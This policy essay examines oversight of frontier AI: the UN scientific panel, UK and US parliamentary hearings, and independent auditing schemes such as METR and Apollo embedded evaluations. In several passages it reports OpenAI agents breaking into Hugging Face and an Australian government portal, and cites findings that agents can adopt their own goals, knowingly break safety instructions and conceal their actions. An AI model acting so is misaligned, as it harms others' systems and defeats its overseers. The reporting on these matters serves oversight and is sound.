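People who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members of the 40-person UN panel whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, including Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. States can have interests at stake too. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian nominee, who it said had links to several Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

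The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and members to keep these disclosures up to date, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the preliminary report contains no such disclosures. The report names the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't state how much each gave or on what conditions. The resolution also encourages private-sector contributions, as long as they are public, so an AI company could help pay for the panel that assesses its products.

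Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They ask for published declarations from every member, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with one report. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

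One argument for including industry experts is that a panel without them would know less. Someone who has run a company's safety tests is more likely to notice which test is missing from a system card. The FDA's record also offers some reassurance. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found no link between committee members' conflicts of interest and how often the FDA rejected their advice. That doesn't show the advice was unbiased, since the FDA could have followed biased advice.

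The EU has chosen the stricter solution of excluding anyone who isn't independent of AI providers. This makes sense for a panel that can start an investigation and may read a competitor's source code. The UN panel only reviews published research, so it could keep its industry members if it published their interests and had them withdraw from drafting passages about their employers.

### Agreeing on the words

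Governments find it harder to dismiss a report if all its writers agree. But a panel of forty can often agree only on a sentence vague enough for every member to accept. If 36 members think a risk is small and four think it is grave, and the panel writes only that "experts see some risk," readers don't learn what either group thinks or how large it is.

The UN panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but gives readers little idea of where its members disagree. They also ask why the report puts so much emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of its best-known members. The panel doesn't explain how it ranked its topics, though it may have good reasons for this emphasis.

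Some differences came out in September, when the panel presented its first thematic brief in New York. Asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A government deciding how cautious to be would want to know who disagrees and why, and it would be better off reading this in the report than inferring it from a press event.

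A panel can show disagreement in several ways. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford made while states were still negotiating the panel's design, suggests notes of dissent and a two-thirds vote when an advisory council can't reach consensus. The IPCC attaches probabilities to words such as "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%. A panel can also publish its votes. The board's 12–6 split on the Fouchier paper showed that a third of the voting members still had doubts. The FDA appears to take such splits into account, because it went against its committees' advice more often when their members were divided.

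Publishing names with the votes could discourage members whose governments are dangerous to contradict. Unsigned notes of dissent would avoid this, but readers would find it harder to judge whether the dissenters had an interest in the matter.

Governments can also influence the wording. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which lets them weaken it but makes it harder for them to disown it later. The UN's AI panel has avoided this so far. When the UN published the September brief, it stated that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval (UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). However, the founding resolution leaves the panel's working methods almost entirely open. In February, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling differences of opinion.

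### Annual reports and monthly models

An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, as Oweke notes, and one from the equivalent body on biodiversity takes about three. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report much faster, within three months of its first meeting, in one three-day session and more than 60 online meetings. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN (2026)). Between September and November 2026, OpenAI alone released three frontier models and shelved a fourth. A yearly report is too infrequent to inform decisions made this often.

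The thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap. The panel published its first on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel found failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The agents' behaviour worried the panel more than these basic security mistakes. It concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

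Two months is quick for an international body, and the brief reached New York in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders. The panel saved time by using evidence that others had collected. For example, its count of the agents and their messages matches the one METR published in August after an investigation that needed OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had refused, the panel would have had no way to find out for itself. It also released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke warns that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The IPCC's long cycle is frustrating, but it gives outside scientists time to find mistakes.

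An annual report can still be useful for decisions made too soon for it to discuss. The UN panel argues that evaluators should test the whole system people will use, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. A regulator can apply that advice to new models as well as existing ones. The EU panel can send an alert whenever it has grounds for one, but Articles 90 to 92 set no deadline for the Commission to act on it.

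## What can parliamentary committees find out and change?

A parliamentary committee can question a company's executives in public, and its members can introduce bills based on what they learn. On AI, committees have drawn some useful admissions from developers and officials, but have had much less success getting test results from them or changing the law.

### Summonses, papers and their limits

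The House of Commons has a select committee for each government department, and these committees may "send for persons, papers and records". The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, has similar powers and may appoint specialist advisers, according to its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses, so a British court can't hold an engineer's evidence against her even if she has signed a nondisclosure agreement. A former OpenAI or Anthropic employee would more likely be sued in the United States, where British privilege may not help.

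Committees struggle to enforce their orders. Anyone who ignores an order commits a contempt of Parliament, but the House of Commons last fined somebody in 1666. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the main campaign to leave the EU, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt in spring 2019, but this did not prevent him from becoming the Prime Minister's chief adviser that summer.

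Committees cannot compel people who stay abroad to appear. Mark Zuckerberg turned down several invitations from the Commons committee that was investigating disinformation in 2018, and its members questioned another Facebook executive beside an empty chair. That autumn, however, the committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the head of a small software company, who had acquired them through a lawsuit in California. He was staying in a London hotel, so Parliament's serjeant at arms was able to go there and bring him in. The committee published a selection of the documents, although a Californian court had sealed them.

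An order for papers can therefore be effective against anyone in Britain who holds them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. It is uncertain, however, how far an order to a local office would cover files held in California.

To get papers from a government department, a committee normally needs the whole House to vote to demand them, as it did over Peter Mandelson's appointment. In principle, MPs could demand AISI's results on a particular model this way. They might only be able to do it once, because developers submit their models to AISI voluntarily and could stop if MPs published the results.

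### What MPs learned on 13 October

MPs had noticed AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill long before the summer of 2026. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concern at suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite companies' agreement to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that refused and publish their justifications. In an April 2026 written answer to a question about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous systems, the minister Kanishka Narayan still described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

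AISI could be slow to answer Parliament too. The Commons business committee asked to meet the institute in July. In a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also questioned how Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds AI research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

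The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to appear before it in letters published on 22 September (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026), and all four companies came. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* incorrectly reported that MPs had "summoned" them. The committee couldn't have ordered Anthropic's eventual witness, Liam Booth-Smith, to attend, because he sits in the House of Lords and a Commons committee has no power to summon a peer.

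The committee ordered the panels so that each had to answer the one before. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, and MPs immediately put their evidence to the companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials came last. This is sensible for a committee without documents, because people who have worked inside a company can suggest what to ask it. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the former staff described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet.

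The companies disagreed about whether they needed a law. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), Booth-Smith said the rules should be mandatory. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some compulsory elements, beginning with incident reporting. When asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, Google DeepMind's Owen Larter replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Meta's Rob Sherman welcomed the fact that Britain already had sector-specific regulators.

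Booth-Smith also told MPs that Anthropic believed its deployed models were safe but was "learning a lot as we go" about how people use them, LBC reported. He accepted that a model could do real harm by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

MPs asked what the companies would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a model. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could stop training or withhold the model, and Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw it if the evidence was convincing. But both said their companies couldn't always switch off a model running on another company's computers, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported. Anthropic would judge whether the evidence was convincing, so AISI's role would remain advisory.

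Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that the institute certifies nothing and doesn't say yes or no to any model. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office (AISI's parent department, according to Infobae), confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

Their answers matter because developers cite government testing as reassurance. Eight days earlier, the speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, had asked the same four companies to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders they hadn't chosen. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not release models it considered unsafe, and cited its work with the American and British governments, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). None of the quoted replies is a plain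 yes. Someone who heard only Dwyer's reply might have assumed that AISI approves OpenAI's models.

### Ten gaps and a new regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) five weeks after the hearing. The report calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It argues that businesses and the public won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, so it presents regulation partly as a way to achieve that growth.

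The report identifies ten gaps in British law. The remedies in the table follow SCL's summary.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers decide which risks are acceptable, using AISI's evidence |
| No legal power to gain access to models | Independent evaluators get "meaningful access" to designated high-risk systems |
| No independent check on developers' safety claims | A regulator can require one |
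| Weak controls on training, testing and internal deployment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
| No compulsory safety assessment before deployment | Developers must substantiate their claims, and do so again after material changes |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | A legal duty to report |
| No power to stop unsafe development or deployment | The regulator can delay or ban deployment and suspend services |
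| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards, with international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting concerns |

Five of the gaps concern what outsiders can learn: access, verification, safety assessments, incidents and whistleblowers. Closing them would help even if ministers never stopped a release. The power to pause training would go further than any of the American state laws.

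The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to hold these powers. A reasonable argument for the separation is that researchers who rely on a developer's cooperation would find it harder to get if they could also ban its product. But the committee also wants evaluators to have a legal right of access, which would make them less dependent on that cooperation. The regulator would need staff who understood AISI's results well enough to defend a ban in court, so the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists in Britain.

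The Joint Committee on Human Rights had recommended a different regulator in September. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a single independent body that would oversee AI firms, issue codes of practice and impose sanctions. In *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) add that the body could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that one body could know enough about both hospitals and law firms. The business committee's regulator would have a narrower job, at least for high-risk systems, but ministers can now answer either committee by pointing to its disagreement with the other.

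The business committee proposes that ministers, rather than developers, set the acceptable level of risk, because ministers are accountable to Parliament. It says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. This would give Parliament more to question ministers about, while the regulator would decide on individual models.

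British nuclear regulators have long treated a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should bear from a nuclear plant, and about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets these limits because they have data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models. At the New York hearing, Google's Alice Friend said there was no sufficiently rigorous scientific basis for giving precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks, while Anthropic's Logan Graham said his company publishes estimates of how likely some threats are.

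If Friend is right, nobody could test a numerical limit set by a minister. The minister could instead list abilities that a model must not have without certain safeguards. Developers' safety frameworks already do roughly this, but an elected politician would now choose the list and be accountable for it.

### What the government has said so far

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* isn't due until January 2027. The human rights committee expected a reply by 14 November. Ludlam and colleagues still described that reply as forthcoming in a commentary dated 17 November.

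The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He read out parts of a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham also disclosed that attackers had apparently used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

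This was valuable information, and Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. But he chose what to disclose, and the passages he read were a general warning with no model names or test results.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, which is close to one of the business committee's demands. But he presents this as an aim for international agreement. In Britain, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation. The business committee had warned ministers not to let the pursuit of an international agreement delay domestic safeguards.

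WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, reports that, that same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing the company's latest model. Burnham had pressed Amodei about the risks in a call two days earlier. The story doesn't link the call to the delay, and Anthropic may well have decided on the delay beforehand.

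### Australia and the US Congress

After OpenAI agents entered an Australian government portal, a parliamentary committee responded by recommending independent audits and early access to models for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. The committee's final report was due at the end of November.

Such an agency can test a model against secret flaws and attack methods that a civilian institute may never see. The drawback is that its work may also be kept secret, as with the NSA's role in the American review, where even the rules have stayed secret. If Australia follows the recommendation, its parliament should require the agency to report at least how many models it tested and whether any developer refused.

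The US Congress has stronger legal powers over frontier developers than the British or Australian parliament, because most of the companies and their files are in the United States. Ignoring a congressional subpoena is a crime, and two former advisers to President Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in prison for it in 2024. But Congress relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, so the threat is weaker when the administration sides with the witness.

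Congress gets much of its information about AI in private. OpenAI and Anthropic gave congressional staff classified briefings in April 2026, and legislators have also met scientists behind closed doors. Private meetings let people ask basic questions without embarrassment and let companies describe weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. But a staff member who learns something alarming in a classified briefing can't simply give it to a legislator to use in a public hearing.

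In June, two days after Trump signed the order on testing frontier models, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a public hearing. Its chair, Andy Ogles, said his committee had already held roundtables, hearings and briefings with the leading laboratories. He promised to watch how CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, carried out its part of the order. The four witnesses came from Google, an industry forum, a security start-up and a digital rights group (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*), and none worked for the agencies that would run the review. The White House later kept the finished framework secret, so voters could not tell how closely the subcommittee was watching.

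Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face in September. Ten House members from both parties then asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They pointed out that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack for about a week, and argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes that the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and that its Speaker had cancelled the last day of votes.

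Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced systems to submit to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Developers that deployed without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The ten House members mentioned dozens of other bipartisan bills on AI.

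### What hearings reveal and what they change

Some of the admissions of October 2026 were not new. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider an agency to license the most capable AI models, but Congress hasn't created one. In Britain, MPs warned in 2024 about AISI's access to models, and de Zoete still described the arrangement as voluntary two and a half years later. Duff Gordon told MPs that voluntary commitments weren't a good long-term plan, but Dwyer had already said much the same in New York.

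The British hearing put the split between the four companies on record, so ministers can no longer assume that the whole industry opposes a law. It also led to a detailed list of powers from a committee on which the governing party has seven of the eleven seats. Neither has yet changed what a developer must do before releasing a model in Britain.

Committee hearings sometimes shape laws passed years later. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, mostly over its prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in serious trouble. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that an FDA reviewer had kept off their market, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. That October, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug works before selling it. Kefauver's hearings alone had not persuaded Congress, but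 they gave it a bill to adapt when the public demanded action. *Guardrails for growth* could serve the same purpose after a serious AI accident.

### Who helps legislators with the technical questions?

Critics often complain that hearings reward display. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied House hearings between 1997 and 2016 and found that members who grandstanded more tended to gain votes at the next election. According to Infobae, Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, told Wired that the October session sought to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation couldn't be trusted. That sounds more like a prosecutor's aim than an investigator's. But the evidence largely supported him, and a company's public refusal to back a law is useful information even if a politician staged the moment.

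A bigger problem is that committee members don't always know what to ask. The companies sent witnesses such as Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith, who run policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. They can state their company's position but may not know how its engineers ran a test. The committee needs someone on its side who can notice when an answer is incomplete.

The US Congress used to have its own office for studying technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Founded in 1972, it served both parties under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1988, it examined the space-based missile defence that President Reagan wanted and found a significant probability that the system's software would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. OTA's staff had worked with classified material, and the public version of the report left out most of three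 chapters because the office and the Pentagon couldn't agree on what to release. The conclusion about the software still appeared, so legislators had an independent assessment to compare with the administration's.

Republicans took control of Congress after the 1994 elections, promising to cut its spending, and ended funding for its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. The office cost only about $20 million a year. Critics had complained that its studies duplicated other work and could take two years, which would be much too slow for frontier models. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive OTA by funding it again.

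The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The office has a right to agencies' records, so it could examine how CAISI, the US testing institute, chooses its tests, but it has no general right to a developer's files. In Britain, a small parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has written short briefings since 1989, and Parliament's committees can hire specialist advisers for particular inquiries.

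For AI, legislators probably need a few advisers who have run evaluations and can answer questions within days more than they need another office that writes long studies. Such an adviser could have prompted MPs to ask Duff Gordon for the figures behind his remark about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a month later. The business committee's inquiry is still open, and the committee plans to return to unanswered questions, so it can still ask whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

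## Can independent auditors act for the public?

If MPs ask whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, they will get OpenAI's own answer. An independent auditor with access to the results could check that answer. An evaluation produces a result, such as a refusal rate of 91.5%. An auditor compares such results with a standard, judges whether the company has met it, and reports to someone who can use the judgement. The standard can be a law, an industry code or the company's own claims.

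METR has done something close to this at Anthropic, which publishes risk reports arguing that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this judgment, though METR had not shown that the models were dangerous.

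METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August edition of that report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone can read the review, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

### Four levels of assurance

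Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need deep but secure access to non-public information. The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. All three organizations could expect more work if governments took up the idea.

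The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company. Tests of a finished model can't show whether a thief could copy its weights, or whether managers listened to the staff who tested it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can judge | Status in January 2026 |
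|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | The best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements | Risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still less taken on trust | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
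| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a deceptive company | Whether the company has misled the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at each higher level. The types of access the paper lists include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For example, an AAL-1 auditor might query a model and ask how the company trained it. An AAL-2 auditor, who judges the company as a whole, would also want records of the meeting that approved a release and interviews with the people who attended. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out a hidden model or training run, which might require records of all the company's chip use that the company couldn't falsify.

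METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, because METR relied on OpenAI for answers to key safety questions. A parliament should therefore check a favourable audit's level before relying on it, and should also check its date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion lapses, because a change to a model or its software can make it misleading within days.

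### Who writes the standard?

Illinois has passed SB 315, the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have technical expertise in the field, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

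The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to give the result the developer would prefer.

According to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, within 30 days after the audit a summary and a redacted report become public, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

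Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls. According to Wilson Sonsini and DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers only the part of the Act on safety frameworks. On that reading, the auditor wouldn't have to check whether the developer had reported incidents on time.

On either reading, the developer writes the framework. If a company has promised to filter questions about dangerous viruses, the auditor can check whether it does, but doesn't have to decide whether a filter is enough. A company that promises less may therefore find it easier to pass the audit.

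The draft Great American AI Act addresses this weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. The federal testing institute, then called CAISI, would license "independent verification organizations", and frontier developers would have to retain one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and, if not, what it should change.

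The draft gave auditors no power to enforce their recommendations. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the version formally introduced would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. A private auditor would then have more power over a frontier developer than any American regulator now has. The federal institute would also be very influential because it could decide who keeps a licence. The draft would give it $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, but that wouldn't protect auditors from a White House that disliked their findings.

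The bill would also override state laws on AI "development" for three years, which could include Illinois's audit law. Transformer doubted it would get far, because House Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed other ways to strengthen audits. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would have a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that failed an audit would therefore go without that defence, even if no regulator acted. However, developers could choose the most lenient of the approved bodies. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules on their conduct, and a way for the public to report auditors who broke those rules.

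### What has happened since September

The White House Accord of 29 September commits its six corporate signatories to four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method.

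On 3 December, government officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to apply. The auditors could usefully help write one, but they would be doing so for the companies that pay them. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well.

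Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

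METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms give METR much more freedom than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but no other evaluator has them yet. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

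Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change. Examiners can also grow too close to the bank. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She later released recordings and said they showed her colleagues deferring to the bank. The New York Fed denied that they had. METR's staff could face similar pressure after months of sharing an office with the people whose work they assess.

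Another METR project shows how much redactions can matter. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from some exceptions noted in the text (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

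Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the speedup could help other developers go faster too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but a company could use it to withhold almost any interesting finding about its research. McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators, so METR's future reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

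Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator raises a different concern. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

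The history of financial auditing is a warning for AI auditing. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

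OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. By then it had dismissed three employees for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees fear for their jobs.

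Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The approach resembles an audit because Apollo Research starts from claims that its evidence could contradict. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

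Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would know that something was missing, but they might never learn, for example, that an engineer had described an ignored warning.

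In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and METR can set its own priorities only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to Altman's promise.

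| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the report? | What follows from a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State officials and the public, with redactions for the public | The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer broke the law |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
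| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | The public, with limited redactions | Anthropic decides |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | The public, with redactions | OpenAI decides |

In all four arrangements, the company chooses who examines it. Under the Accord, even a damning report may never leave the company.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

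OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might not be trustworthy. Both groups published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

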